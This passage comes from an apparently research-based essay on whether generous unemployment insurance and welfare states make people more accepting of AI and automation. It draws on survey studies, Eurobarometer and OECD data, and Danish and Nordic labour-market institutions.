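A mismatch between the help politicians favour and the help the public wants can't explain much of the backlash against open markets. Dür and colleagues surveyed 625 legislators in 19 European countries and the public in three. The public was keener than legislators on tax cuts and tariffs and less keen on infrastructure projects, but these differences were small, and both groups broadly favoured infrastructure and tax cuts.

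The small scale of the help seems a more likely reason, at least in the United States. Some voters may also want recognition that benefits do not give. Economists who studied the tariffs of 2018 and 2019 suggest that the tariffs could win votes in places hurt by imports as a show of solidarity, even without bringing back jobs.

### Do people see AI as they see trade?

In *Attitudes Toward Artificial Intelligence (AI) and Globalization*, Magistro, Borwein and colleagues (2025) directly compared opinions of offshoring and generative AI. They ran a conjoint experiment, in which 6,000 respondents from the United States and Canada chose between scenarios with different effects on jobs and prices. The scenarios' features varied at random, so the researchers could work out how much each feature mattered.

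People preferred AI to offshoring. The preference was strongest among Democrats, while Republicans and Canadians varied more in their support. In every scenario, respondents cared at least as much about price changes as about employment changes.

The finding on prices fits poorly with the compensation hypothesis, which is mostly about jobs. If people care as much about prices as about jobs, cheaper goods and services might increase acceptance of AI more than better unemployment benefits would. And if a government funded those benefits with a tax that companies passed on to customers, it could lose some of the support it was trying to gain.

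An earlier experiment in Spain suggests why people might be more accepting of machines than of foreign competition. In late 2018, researchers asked 3,100 people of working age to imagine a company that dismisses almost all its workers and moves production elsewhere. They randomly varied the destination (another Spanish region, Portugal or China) and whether new workers or robots would do the work. When the company hired new workers in another part of Spain, 48% wanted the government to prevent the move. The share was 55% when the new workers were Portuguese and 57% when they were Chinese. When robots did the work, the share was not clearly higher than 48% for any of the three destinations.

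None of this changed how people wanted the government to treat the dismissed workers. In all versions, close to 57% favoured financial compensation and 79% favoured retraining. In a separate part of the survey, respondents considered people who had lost their jobs to technology just as deserving of a guaranteed income as those who had lost them to offshoring or bad management.

About half of the Spanish respondents wanted the government to step in even when robots took over, so the results don't show that the Spanish were relaxed about robots. The robots in the scenario were also in a different place from the old factory, so some respondents may have been objecting to the move. An insurance company can replace its claims staff with an AI system without moving anything. The survey also took place four years before ChatGPT was released.

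American research fits the Spanish results. Wu (2021), in *Misattributed blame?*, argues that people tend to blame immigrants and workers abroad for economic harm and to discount technology's role. In another experiment, people normally preferred unemployment compensation and training to import barriers by a wide margin. But reading about jobs lost to trade increased their demand for trade protection much more than their demand for financial help.

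Burgoon, Buzzelli and colleagues (2023), in *Globalisation and automation as sources of labour-market competition*, used a 2018 conjoint experiment in 13 European countries to study preferences for a possible European unemployment insurance scheme. People worried about globalisation and people worried about automation both preferred more generous benefits with fewer conditions. Only those worried about globalisation also wanted less redistribution between countries and more national control.

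### How far the analogy goes

These comparisons give some reason for optimism about compensation for AI. People who worry about machines want better benefits, much as people who worry about trade do, but they have no obvious foreigner to blame. Other things being equal, a government should therefore find it easier with AI than with trade to offer compensation instead of restrictions.

But opinion about AI may be changing. Borwein, Magistro and Alvarez surveyed 6,056 Americans and Canadians and found that a substantial group saw AI as a threat that would harm consumers and replace workers' skills. People in this group tended to prefer policies that delay job losses to policies that help workers adapt, so compensation seems to be their second choice. People could also easily come to blame AI companies the way they blame foreign countries in arguments about trade.

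AI may also threaten different workers than trade did. Trade with poorer countries mainly threatened less-skilled workers, while high earners could expect to gain. Generative AI can do much well-paid office work, so some of the people who became less supportive of trade when they heard about compensation might want compensation themselves this time. That could widen support for a generous scheme, but fewer people would feel secure enough in their own jobs to be happy paying to compensate others.

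Deciding who qualifies would probably be harder for AI than for trade. When a factory closes and its customers start buying from Mexico, an investigator can ask the customers. A freelance translator who gradually loses clients has no employer to investigate and lacks the two colleagues needed to file a petition. Even in a large company, managers may cut staff for several reasons and mention AI only when they think it will impress investors. Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, has nevertheless proposed help for displaced workers modelled on Trade Adjustment Assistance. Such a scheme could easily repeat the delays that reduced trust in the original, unless it dropped the requirement to prove the cause and worked more like ordinary unemployment insurance.

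Compensation does not address every objection to trade. *The Fair Trade Challenge to Embedded Liberalism* (Ehrlich, 2010) points out that it can build support for trade only if people oppose trade because of lost jobs and income. Supporters of fair trade object to environmental damage and poor labour standards, and retraining workers in Ohio does not make a factory in Bangladesh safer. Better labour standards might win them over, just as stricter safety rules might reassure people who fear losing control of AI.

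## Whether people in generous welfare states accept technology more

Studies of trade can only suggest how people with good social insurance might react to a new technology. In *Embedding technological transformation*, Lim (2020) tested the link directly with data from the World Values Survey of 2010–2014. Lim combined answers to four questions about technology into an index from 0 to 2.7, with higher scores for more favourable views. The main analysis compares the scores of 68,303 people in 53 countries with their governments' social spending as a share of GDP.

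People scored higher where governments spent more. Each extra percentage point of GDP went with a rise of 0.009 on the index. Pakistan spent 0.2% of GDP and Sweden 26%, so the difference in spending would account for this much of a gap between them:

0.009 × (26 − 0.2) ≈ 0.23

That is less than 9% of the scale, for about as large a difference in social spending as one can find anywhere. Realistic reforms are much smaller. If a government permanently raised spending on unemployment benefits by 0.8 points of GDP, the average OECD rise during the pandemic, the same calculation would give an increase of 0.007, which no opinion poll could detect. (This assumes that a euro spent on unemployment benefits has the same effect as a euro spent on pensions, which is unlikely.)

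### Rich countries and poor countries

Lim also analysed developing and developed countries separately. The coefficient was 0.022 in developing countries and 0.005 in the 19 developed countries, where it was not statistically significant. Ten extra percentage points of GDP would therefore go with a rise of 0.22 in a developing country and 0.05 in a developed one.

Perhaps most of the effect on acceptance comes from the first layer of protection, as the insurance example would predict. With logarithmic utility, raising a worker's benefit from 10% to 20% of her old pay makes unemployment less bad by as much as raising it from 40% to 80%. People with no safety net have a lot to fear from a machine that can do their job, and even a small benefit would help them.

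A developing country that spends more on social programmes probably also has better schools, more reliable electricity and a more competent government, so its citizens may accept technology more because they have had better experiences with it. And with only 19 countries, Lim could have missed a modest effect among the rich ones. But the estimate for rich countries is less than a quarter of the one for developing countries, so the small sample doesn't fully explain the difference.

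The weak result is probably more relevant to AI. A government can expand unemployment insurance to compensate workers for AI only if it already has some, and most governments with unemployment insurance are in richer countries.

The index also measures attitudes to technology in general. Someone who answered in 2012 might have been thinking of mobile phones or medical equipment, but few would have been thinking of programs that could write their reports. Lim's results are good evidence of how people in different welfare states felt about technology a decade ago, but they are not evidence of how the same people feel about AI.

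### Who should benefit most

Pensions and health care make up most social spending, so Lim also examined three institutions closer to the labour market: unemployment insurance coverage, active labour market policy, and wage coordination, in which unions and employers set pay across whole industries instead of firm by firm. Wage coordination could matter because it limits how far the lowest wages fall when machines reduce demand for unskilled work.

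Low-skilled people tend to be more sceptical of technological change than high-skilled people. If strong unions, broad benefit coverage and heavy spending on retraining reassure those with most to lose, the gap should be smaller where these institutions are stronger. Lim found evidence consistent with this. But comparable data exist for only a few countries, and the three institutions tend to occur together, notably in the Nordic countries. It's therefore hard to say which of them matters, or whether something else about those countries narrows the gap.

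It is also unclear how much of a gap remains to be narrowed between more and less educated workers. In 2024, the OECD's Risks that Matter survey asked workers in 27 countries how technology would affect their jobs over the next five years. Thomas reports in *More Effective Social Protection for Stronger Economic Growth* that 34% of highly educated workers and 33% of others expected to be replaced by someone providing a similar service on an internet platform. Two years earlier, highly educated workers had been 5 percentage points more likely than others to expect this. In 2024, less educated workers were 1 percentage point more likely to be concerned about losing a job because they lacked technological skills.

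The University of Exeter's *Consistent social divides across Europe about perceptions of AI and job security* describes a YouGov survey of more than 11,000 adults in eight countries. Social groups differed in their views on what generative AI tools like ChatGPT mean for job security, and the differences were remarkably similar in all eight countries. These included Austria, the Netherlands, Britain, Hungary and Poland, whose welfare states differ a lot. If generous insurance did much to reassure exposed groups, the divides would probably look different in Austria and Hungary, though similar patterns don't necessarily mean gaps of equal size.

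Lim also found that people who embraced technological change supported the welfare state more than sceptics did. A public that likes technology might therefore vote for generous social programmes, which would produce a correlation between generous welfare and acceptance of technology even if the programmes reassured nobody. The finding also seems partly at odds with research on trade, in which insecure people wanted more protection. Lim thinks that welfare programmes and attitudes to technology influence each other, which seems likely.

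### Robots, fear and inequality

Other studies used survey questions specifically about robots and jobs. One of the earliest, *Fear of robots at work* (Dekker, Salomons and van der Waal, 2017), analysed the answers of 11,206 people in 20 European countries to a 2012 Eurobarometer survey (the European Union's regular opinion poll). People in economic positions that robots were more likely to harm were more afraid of robots at work. People in countries with worse economic conditions and weaker protection from market forces were also more afraid, "to some extent".

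In *Are Robots/AI Viewed as More of a Workforce Threat in Unequal Societies?*, Shoss and Ciarlante (2022) describe the study's evidence on economic conditions and safety nets as inconsistent and largely non-significant. Only about 10% of the variation in fear was between countries, and the rest was between people in the same country, who live under the same national policies.

Shoss and Ciarlante proposed a different explanation, income inequality. In a very unequal country, people have further to fall if they lose their position, so they might be quicker to see a new technology as a threat. To test this, they used responses from 13,294 employed people in the 28 countries then in the EU, collected in a March 2017 Eurobarometer survey. The survey asked whether people agreed that robots and AI "steal peoples' jobs" and that more jobs would disappear than would be created. On a scale from 1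 (total disagreement) to 4 (total agreement), the average across both statements was 3.06, so workers tended to agree.

The researchers measured inequality with the Gini index, which is 0 if every household has the same income and 100 if one household has all the income. They adjusted for GDP per capita and for people's education, age, gender, politics, digital skills and whether they thought a robot could do their job. Each extra Gini point was associated with a 0.03-point rise in perceived threat on a four-point scale, so two countries ten Gini points apart would differ by about 0.3, a noticeable gap. People who had worked with a robot scored about 0.10 lower than those who had not, which is about the difference associated with three Gini points.

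A broader United Nations measure, which adds inequality in education and life expectancy, gave a similar result. People who considered class inequality an important problem in their country also saw robots and AI as more of a threat, regardless of the official inequality figures. This finding is weaker evidence, since pessimistic people may well answer both questions negatively.

These results support the compensation hypothesis only indirectly. Social insurance benefits and taxes reduce inequality, but a country can also be equal because its employers pay similar wages or because most of its people went to good schools. Shoss and Ciarlante did not measure unemployment benefits, and the statements they used were about jobs in general, not people's own jobs.

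The association between inequality and perceived threat was the same for people who placed themselves in the working class as for those who placed themselves higher, which counts against an insurance explanation. If inequality frightened people because it meant a weak safety net, it should have frightened those near the bottom most. Working-class respondents did see a greater threat overall, but this was true in equal and unequal countries alike. Either well-off people also worry about losing their position, as some psychologists argue, or inequality is a proxy for something that affects everyone, such as low trust.

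Europeans seem only slightly less afraid of job losses from AI and robots than they were before most of them had used a chatbot. According to data.europa.eu, the EU's data portal, two-thirds of Europeans agree that AI and robots steal people's jobs, and 66% believe that more jobs could disappear than emerge. Euronews compares the share who fear job losses, also 66%, with 72% in an earlier survey.

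### The benefit a person would actually get

Two people in the same country can have very different protection, which national averages don't show. Suppose a country pays every jobseeker a flat 12,000 a year. A cleaner who earned 20,000 gets 60% of her previous pay, while a lawyer who earned 100,000 gets 12%. An earnings-related scheme that paid 60% of previous earnings would give the cleaner the same 12,000 but the lawyer 60,000. Real schemes usually cap the payment, so the lawyer would get less than this.

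Funke's conference paper *Economic Insecurity in the Industry 4.0* uses this difference to test whether benefits reduce people's fear of automation. It matches household-level data on unemployment benefits in 15 welfare states to three waves of the Risks that Matter survey, with more than 40,000 respondents. It also adjusts for how easily machines could automate each person's occupation, because a bookkeeper may fear automation more than a nurse does, whatever their benefits.

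In earnings-related systems, people who would receive higher benefits were less likely to think that automation threatened their economic security. In flat-rate systems, people generally felt more threatened, especially higher earners, even those whose jobs were objectively at relatively low risk.

This is the best evidence so far that the design of social insurance affects how people perceive automation, because it measures what a household would receive. It also fits Anderson and Pontusson's results, in which unemployment benefits seemed to reassure workers but total social spending did not.

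The comparison between the two types of system is less reliable than the comparison within them, because it covers only 15 countries and flat-rate countries may share other features that make people nervous. Britain, for example, has a flat-rate benefit and also makes it fairly easy for employers to dismiss workers. The comparison within earnings-related systems is also limited, because households with higher benefits tend to have higher earnings and probably more savings.

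If the result holds up, it matters more for AI than it did for industrial robots, because AI threatens more of the well-paid office workers whom flat-rate benefits protect least. A government could raise a flat benefit substantially and help many poor households without easing the worries of workers such as accountants. However, Funke measures how people perceive their own economic risk, not whether they accept the technology.

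### Where recent surveys place the generous countries

If generous welfare states made people comfortable with AI, countries like France, Austria and Sweden should stand out in international polls. Sweden does, but France stands out for the opposite reason. Eurobarometer's *Artificial Intelligence and the future of work* (2025), based on interviews from April and May 2024, asked people in all 27 EU countries about the current impact of "the most recent digital technologies", including AI. These were the shares who considered the impact positive:

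| Impact on | EU | Highest | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own job (workers only) | about 66% | Malta 85%, Sweden 78%, Lithuania 76% | Portugal 56%, France 57%, Romania 61% |
| The economy | 62% | Slovenia 78%, Lithuania 77%, Malta 75% | France 48%, Romania 51%, Portugal 54% |
| Society | 56% | Lithuania 71%, Denmark 70%, Finland 68% | France 43%, Slovenia 47%, Germany and Romania 50% |
| Quality of life | 62% | Malta 77%, Lithuania 74%, Netherlands and Sweden 71% | France, Portugal and Romania 54% |

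At least one of the three Nordic members of the EU is near the top on three of the four questions, and none is near the bottom on any. This continues an older pattern. A study by Gnambs and Appel, which Shoss and Ciarlante summarise, found that northern Europeans had more positive attitudes to robots than southern Europeans in surveys between 2012 and 2017.

France, whose public social spending is among the highest in the world, comes last or second to last on every question, and ties for last on quality of life. Lithuania and Malta, which spend much less, are near the top on almost all of them. Across the EU as a whole, high social spending does not predict whether people like digital technology, although the Nordic figures alone would seem to strongly support the hypothesis.

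Age could be hiding a real effect of generosity. Among Europeans aged 55 and over, 49% thought these technologies improved their quality of life, compared with 79% of those aged 15 to 24. Countries with many old people spend more on pensions, so they will tend to look both generous and sceptical. That might explain a little of the French result, but it can't explain why Finland, which also has an old population and spends about as much, is so much more positive about what technology does for society.

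Changes over time are a slightly better test, because they compare each country with its own past. Between March 2017 and spring 2024, the share of people who saw technology as having a positive impact on the economy fell in all 27 countries, although Eurobarometer also changed the wording of the question a little. Austria and Finland spend about the same share of GDP on social protection, but optimism about the economic impact fell by 19 points in Austria, one of the steepest drops in the EU, and by only 6 in Finland, one of the smallest. Optimism about the impact on society fell by 15 points in the Netherlands, also one of the largest drops. A generous welfare state evidently does not stop people from becoming less positive about technology.

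Countries rank differently again when workers are asked about their own jobs. In the OECD's 2024 survey, 49% of workers in Türkiye thought a robot would probably replace them within five years, compared with 19% in Austria. On average, about a third of workers in the 27 countries expected an AI tool to take over their job.

Türkiye has a much smaller welfare state than Austria, so this contrast seems to fit the hypothesis, but Austrians also expected little good from technology. Only 30% of them thought it would make their job less dangerous or physically demanding, against an average of 48%. In South Korea, 75% thought technology would make their work safer, and 49% thought someone on an internet platform would replace them. These questions seem to measure partly how much change people expect, so Austria's low score may owe as much to a belief that little will change as to confidence in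 unemployment support.

Country rankings also depend on the question asked, so researchers could probably find a question that supports the theory they favour. Lithuania was near the top of every Eurobarometer ranking in the table, but in the OECD survey only 39% of Lithuanians thought that technology would make their job less boring or stressful, compared with an average of 53%. Slovenia ranked first in the EU on technology's benefits for the economy but second to last on its benefits for society.

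Among people in rich countries, Americans are often the most negative about technology. *Automation from the Worker's Perspective* (2024), an international survey of workers, found broadly positive views of automation in every country it covered, but Americans were the most pessimistic. American unemployment benefits are meagre for a rich country, which fits the hypothesis. But the United States also builds most of the leading AI systems, and Americans hear a lot of alarming predictions from the people who build them.

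People in countries that are less optimistic about technology can still be more accepting of a particular use of AI. Across the EU, 16% of people thought that employers should use AI to fire workers automatically, according to Euronews. The share was 33% in Poland and 28% in Romania. Neither country is known for generous unemployment benefits, and Romanians were among the least positive in the EU about what digital technology does for them. If compensation were the main reason people accept automated dismissal, support should have been highest in Denmark, where benefits are generous.

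### Income, democracy and the economic outlook

Outside Europe, the countries most enthusiastic about AI are mostly not generous welfare states. Stanford University's AI research institute (Stanford HAI, 2026) lists Southeast Asian countries among the world's most optimistic about AI. More than 80% of people in Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Singapore expect AI to change their lives profoundly within three to five years. All four countries spend a much smaller share of national income on social protection than European countries do.

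Good economic prospects may explain more of this enthusiasm. Ipsos' *Conflicting Global Perceptions around AI present Mixed Signals for Brands*, a report on 30 countries, concludes that excitement about AI seems tied to people's economic outlook. People whose living standards have risen for twenty years as new technologies arrived have a reason to expect the next one to help too. People in France or Italy, where growth has been slow, have less reason to expect that, even if their welfare benefits are generous.

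The level of national income predicts attitudes to technology less consistently. In the 2017 European data, people in richer countries did not see robots and AI as significantly less threatening. Worldwide, people in poorer countries now accept AI more readily, the opposite of what we would expect if wealth and security made people relaxed about technology.

*Democracy and AI Acceptance* (Kiss and Rosa-García, 2025) offers a political explanation. It compares average acceptance of AI with a democracy index that runs from 0 to 10, using a survey of 48,340 adults in 47 countries conducted between November 2024 and January 2025. More democratic countries were less accepting. Countries five points higher on the index, roughly the difference between a hybrid regime and a full democracy, scored about 0.67 lower on average on a seven-point acceptance scale. The difference fell to about 0.23 after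 adjusting for GDP per capita, age, gender, education and knowledge of AI. Democracy scores also accounted for 35–40% of the gap in attitudes between emerging economies and rich ones.

The pattern held when Kiss and Rosa-García left out China, Egypt, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, when they replaced current democracy scores with scores from 2017, and when they allowed for how individualistic each culture is. They suggest that people used to opaque decisions by the state may be less bothered by opaque decisions by a machine. It's also possible that people in democracies feel freer to complain to a pollster. The survey used online panels, which probably over-represent educated city-dwellers in poorer countries. The full model has 11 variables and only 47 countries, so the exact size of the effect is very uncertain.

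Most generous welfare states are rich democracies, whose citizens are, on the whole, among the people who accept AI least. Kiss and Rosa-García did not include welfare-state generosity in their models, so generosity could still increase acceptance, but by less than other features of rich democracies reduce it. Even so, the simple pattern that Lim found for technology in 2010–2014, with more favourable views where governments spent more, does not seem to hold for AI.

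### Trust and familiarity

Political trust is the obvious alternative explanation for Nordic calm about AI, since it is high in the Nordic countries. Evidence from elsewhere suggests that trust can go with positive views of AI even where institutions are weaker. According to Kiss and Rosa-García, Pham and colleagues surveyed 4,004 people in eight European countries and found that people in flawed democracies trusted government bodies more than people in full democracies did, and had a more positive attitude to AI overall. But they found no such difference in trust in specific AI systems.

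The quality of government is hard to separate from wealth. Vu and Lim (a different Lim) found in the 2017 Eurobarometer that people who saw a threat to jobs in general were less accepting of AI and robots. This perceived threat depended on a country-level factor that combined GDP per capita, government effectiveness and innovation. Sweden scores well on all three and on benefits, so surveying more Swedes would not help separate their effects.

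How a state treats its claimants may matter as much as what it pays them. Eurobarometer asked how digital technologies, such as apps for making claims or systems that adjust payments automatically, affect social security benefits. In Sweden 77% called the effect positive, but in the Netherlands only 55% did, the second-lowest share in the EU. The Dutch are otherwise fairly keen on digital technology. A likely reason for the low share is the childcare benefits scandal, in which the Dutch tax authority, relying partly on an algorithm, wrongly accused thousands of parents of fraud. Because the Dutch welfare state is generous, the government had more opportunities to use software badly.

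Familiarity with the technology is probably a stronger influence than any of these. In Sweden, 94% of workers consider their digital skills good enough for their job, compared with 61% in Romania. Across the EU, 78% of workers who knew how their employer used digital technologies thought these had a positive impact on their job, against 48% of those who did not know. In the 47-country data, adding people's knowledge of AI, training and confidence in using it to the model raised the share of national differences in acceptance it explained from 49% to 88%. The causation could run either way, because people who like AI are more likely to learn about it. Familiarity also isn't wholly separate from the welfare state, since some generous countries provide public training.

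Differences in occupation could also make insurance seem to reduce fear of technology more than it does. Nordic welfare states employ unusually many nurses, carers and civil servants. In the OECD survey, only 17% of workers in health and social work and 19% in public administration and defence expected a robot to replace them, compared with 30% to 40% in most industries and 53% in mining. A Danish carer may feel safe from robots because she has good unemployment insurance, or because she doesn't think a robot could do her job. To separate these explanations, researchers have to compare people in similar occupations who would receive different benefits, as Funke did. They also have to ask these people whether they want the technology, as well as whether they fear it.

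## Nordic flexicurity and workers' acceptance of new technology

People who think insurance makes workers relaxed about technology usually point to Denmark's flexicurity system. ynet's *מפטרת בלי בעיה* (2026), an Israeli news article, reports that 42% of Danish companies use AI, compared with an EU average of 20%. In it, a deputy governor of Denmark's central bank says that flexicurity softens the effect on employment. The adoption figures don't show what Danish workers think of AI, because managers decide whether a company uses it.

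### A dismissal in Denmark

A claims handler who has spent five years at a Danish insurance company and earns 45,000 kroner a month (about €6,000) might lose her job to an AI system.

Dismissal in Denmark is easy, but she first gets four months' notice. The notice period for salaried employees rises from one month for new staff to six months after nine years, according to Life in Denmark's government guide *Resignation and termination*.

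Danish unemployment insurance is voluntary, so her income afterwards depends on whether she joined an unemployment insurance fund. The 21 funds are private associations, but the state pays for most of the benefits, according to *Unemployment insurance funds* by STAR, the Danish labour market agency. To claim, she needs at least a year's membership and earnings of at least 286,632 kroner over the past three years, according to Life in Denmark's *Unemployment benefits*. If she never joined, she can apply only for a lower, means-tested benefit.

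The insurance pays up to 90% of her old salary, capped at 22,041 kroner a month in 2026 (Retsinformation, 2025, the official legal database). People with four years' unbroken membership and high enough earnings can get up to 26,198 kroner for roughly the first three months. The claims handler would receive 58% of her former salary at first and 49% afterwards, before tax. She can draw benefits for two years within a three-year period. Each hour she works in the meantime, even in a temporary job, gives her two more hours of benefit.

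In return, she must register as a jobseeker on her first day of unemployment, look for work, keep a log of her applications and be able to start a job at one day's notice. That includes jobs the municipality refers her to, according to a guide from Lederne (2026), an organisation for managers with its own fund.

The rules on interviews and training changed on 1 July 2026. STAR's *IT-Nyhedsbrev til jobcentre & a-kasser* (2026) explains that an unemployed worker's unemployment insurance fund must normally interview her at least twice in the first three months, after which her municipality takes over. After six months at the latest, she has a right and a duty to start an activation programme, such as a course or a work placement. *The "Danish model"* (Larsen, 2026) says that such programmes give people skills and also discipline them into finding work.

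Unemployed Danes find work relatively quickly. In 2023, 42% had found work by the following quarter, compared with an EU average of 24%, according to Københavns Kommune (2025), Copenhagen's city government. Older people find work more slowly. *Ledighed blandt seniorer* (2025), published by Ældre Sagen, a charity for older people, reports that about one in three unemployed people found work within three months in 2024, but only about one in four of those aged 60 to 64.

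### Sweden and Norway

In Sweden, the same claims handler would have more protection against dismissal. Swedish employers who cut staff must usually dismiss the most recently hired first, although the law allows exceptions.

She would also get help from a job-security council, a non-profit body that employers and unions run together under a collective agreement. The council for office staff in private companies dates from 1974, and the one for manual workers from 2004. The councils are separate from the state's employment service, and employers fund them with a small percentage of payroll. An adviser can start working with her during her notice period, and the council may pay for a short course.

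A 2022 Swedish reform gave employers more freedom over whom to dismiss. In exchange, workers in mid-career gained a right to study for up to 44 weeks while receiving most of their salary, subject to a cap. This is close to the bargain the compensation hypothesis describes. But the main confederation of manual workers' unions refused to sign the underlying agreement in 2020 and joined only a year later.

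Norway has compulsory state unemployment insurance instead of voluntary funds, and its dismissal rules are stricter than Denmark's. "Flexicurity" therefore describes Denmark well but Norway and Sweden poorly. If people in all three countries are calm about technology, easy dismissal combined with generous benefits can't be the whole reason.

### Strict dismissal rules and felt security

*Job security and job protection* (Clark and Postel-Vinay, 2009) uses survey data from 12 European countries to compare how secure workers felt in different types of job. Workers in permanent private-sector jobs and in temporary jobs felt more secure where unemployment benefits were more generous. They felt less secure where dismissal rules were stricter, even though such rules make it harder for employers to dismiss workers.

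This could be because strict rules also make employers cautious about hiring. A worker in a well-protected job is less likely to lose it, but losing it would be worse because few other jobs are available. Causation could also run the other way, since voters who feel insecure may demand stricter rules.

In Anderson and Pontusson's study, stricter rules did make workers feel more secure, but only in their current jobs. Clark and Postel-Vinay's measure probably also reflects how easily people think they could find another job. The two studies' findings on benefits agree.

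Clark and Postel-Vinay also looked at permanent public employees, who felt the most secure. Among them, neither benefits nor dismissal rules were correlated with how secure they felt. (A 2004 draft of the study did find some correlation.) The lack of correlation makes it less likely that national character explains the results. If people in generous countries were more trusting or cheerful, their civil servants should have felt more secure too.

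Later survey data support the finding on benefits. *Institutions versus market forces* (2011) analyses a survey of 22 European countries from 2008 and 2009, at the start of the financial crisis. It finds that policies that protect people's income and skills do more for their sense of security than policies that protect their current job. But Chung (2010), using the same survey in *Employment insecurity of European individuals*, found that economic conditions explained more of the differences between countries than institutions did.

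Generous policies may also make job insecurity easier to live with. Using data from 22 countries in 2010, Carr and Chung found initial evidence that worry about work harms life satisfaction less where benefits and active labour market policy are more generous. If a Danish worker and a worker elsewhere thought AI equally likely to take their jobs, the Danish worker could therefore suffer less from the thought.

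### Protecting workers, not jobs

In 2017 Ylva Johansson, then Sweden's employment minister, told the *New York Times* that Sweden would protect workers and not jobs. Nordic unions have broadly taken the same view. They can do so because they mostly negotiate for whole industries. An industry-wide union can keep members who move to another employer when their factory automates, whereas a union that represents only that factory would lose them. Industry-wide bargaining also lets unions claim part of the gains from new technology as higher pay.

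AI has made unions more cautious. FAOS (2024), a research centre at the University of Copenhagen, reported that unions in Denmark and Sweden were particularly concerned about job losses, while employers emphasised retraining. Both sides were sceptical of new laws and preferred to negotiate solutions themselves.

On 2 October 2026, Norway's government signed an agreement on the use of AI at work with eight organisations of employers and employees, the first of its kind in the Nordic countries (Bevanger, 2026, *Tripartite "superpower" to help roll out AI in Norwegian working life*). The agreement runs until the end of 2029. The aims listed in Xinhua's *Norway reaches agreement with labor, employer groups on workplace AI use* (2026) include employee participation, training, preventing exclusion and sharing the benefits of AI, but none concerns unemployment benefits.

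Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, said in the press release that the government would also keep pushing for stricter controls on the most advanced AI models. The government evidently thinks it can encourage AI at work while restricting the systems it considers most dangerous.

Norwegian unions welcomed the agreement partly because they thought employers had been leaving them out. In a June 2026 survey by Akademikerne, a federation of professional associations, one in four people with higher education said that union representatives had no part in introducing AI at their workplace. Some critics think unions share the blame. Hilde Nagell, an adviser at the think tank Agenda, argues that unions have forgotten the clear conditions they once set for new technology (Hagen, 2026, *LO hadde en hånd på rattet da datamaskinene kom*).

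Swedish unions argue that AI changes how employers organise and monitor work, so employees should help decide how to introduce it. B.T.'s *Ekspert er optimistisk trods frygt for AI på arbejdsmarkedet* (2026) describes a survey in which Danes were far more likely to expect AI to benefit companies than employees. An analyst at a labour-movement think tank told the newspaper that workers would need more investment in training to keep benefiting.

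Nordic unions are therefore asking mainly for influence and training. This doesn't show that income protection is unimportant to them, since their members already have it. Unions in a country with poor benefits might well ask for better benefits first.

### Is insurance the reason?

Denmark's history suggests that generous insurance did not initially persuade unions to accept the employer's right to hire and fire. They accepted it in 1899, after a long lockout, some seventy years before the state paid for anything like today's benefits. Larsen dates the flexible labour market to that year, modern unemployment insurance to 1969–70, and active labour market policy to the 1990s. Insurance may still have helped the agreement to last.

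The Nordic countries' size and openness might explain some of their acceptance of technology. A Danish manufacturer that sells most of its goods abroad will lose orders if its competitors automate and it doesn't, so its workers may think they would also lose their jobs if they refused new machines. But Belgium is also small and open, with similar spending on unemployment benefits. In Schaffer and Spilker's data, Belgians were far less positive about globalisation than Danes. If attitudes to technology follow the same pattern, neither openness nor generous benefits is enough to make workers accept it.

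Bargaining power is harder to rule out because strong unions, wage coordination and good benefits tend to occur together, as Lim's study showed. Researchers could separate the effects of bargaining power and insurance in Norway, where compulsory insurance covers employees whether or not their employer listens to the union. If they compared workers in similar jobs whose representatives did and did not help introduce AI, insurance could not explain a difference between the two groups.

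Swedish workers rate their digital skills far higher than Romanian workers do, and a similar comparison within one country would help separate the effect of skills from that of insurance. If well-insured people with poor skills were as wary of AI in Sweden as in Romania, skills would be a better explanation than insurance.

Evidence on the role of trust is limited. *Perceptions of Job Security in Europe's Ageing Workforce* (Hank and Erlinghagen, 2009) examined workers aged 50 and over in 11 countries in 2004. Neither average social trust nor employment protection explained why workers felt more secure in their jobs in some countries than in others. The study did not cover acceptance of new technology, where trust might still matter.

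Comparing insured and uninsured Danes would not be enough to show whether insurance changes attitudes to AI, because people choose whether to join an unemployment insurance fund. Krifa's *Usikre tider får danskerne til at storme ind i a-kasserne* (2026) reports that the funds gained almost 21,000 members in the second half of 2025, although employment was at a record high. Krifa, which runs one of the funds, attributes this to growing global uncertainty. If worried people are more likely to buy insurance, a survey could find that insured people are more afraid of AI even if the insurance reassures them.

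Benefit cuts provide a better test. In 2010 Denmark's parliament halved the maximum duration of unemployment benefits from four years to two. If insurance were the main reason Danes accept technology, acceptance should have fallen afterwards. Nobody seems to have surveyed the same people about technology before and after the cut. But in 2024 Danes were still among the most positive Europeans about technology's effect on society, so any drop was probably small or temporary.

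That is only weak evidence against the insurance explanation. Most unemployed Danes find work well within two years, so losing the third and fourth years of benefit may not have worried them much. Jobs have also been plentiful, with unemployment at 2.9% in December 2025 according to Statistics Denmark. A cut in the monthly payment during a recession would be a stronger test.

Denmark's current reform may offer another research opportunity. *Ti centrale initiativer* (2025), from the Danish employment ministry (Beskæftigelsesministeriet), announces a three-year trial with 100,000 participants in which unemployment insurance funds keep responsibility for unemployed members for four months instead of three. In a smaller trial, 25,000 people can choose who supports them. Surveys of the participants could show whether better treatment makes people more confident about technology. They could not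 show the effect of benefit levels, because the trials change who helps the unemployed and not how much money they receive.

### What AI has done to Danish jobs so far

Denmark has unusually good data on AI and employment. In *AI Adoption and Firm Size*, Bonin, Darougheh and Kuchler (2026) matched an official survey of companies' technology use to monthly records of every wage payment in the country. They identified firms that first used AI in 2023 and similar firms without AI, and estimated each firm's employment trend from 2021 and 2022. They then compared how far the two groups departed from those trends.

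Before 2023 the two groups followed their trends almost identically. A gap then opened, reaching about 6% after two years and 11% by late 2025. It came entirely from firms with fewer than 100 full-time-equivalent employees, which ended up about 15% below trend. Larger firms kept their total employment on trend but moved jobs out of the occupations most exposed to AI.

| Outcome at firms that adopted AI in 2023 | Change by late 2025 |
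|---|---|
| Employment in occupations exposed to AI | about 25% below trend |
| Employment in other occupations | about 7% below trend |
| Wages | no detectable effect |

The firms shrank by hiring fewer people, not by dismissing more. The drop in hiring was largest among young university graduates. Total Danish employment has hardly changed, and Signe Krogstrup, a governor of the central bank, thinks the people these firms would have hired have found jobs elsewhere, according to Xinhua's *Danish firms hire fewer workers after adopting AI* (2026).

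Bonin and colleagues do not claim that AI caused the gap. A small firm that plans to stop growing might buy AI tools as part of that plan. They also calculate that adoption accounts for only about a quarter of the extra job losses in industries more exposed to AI.

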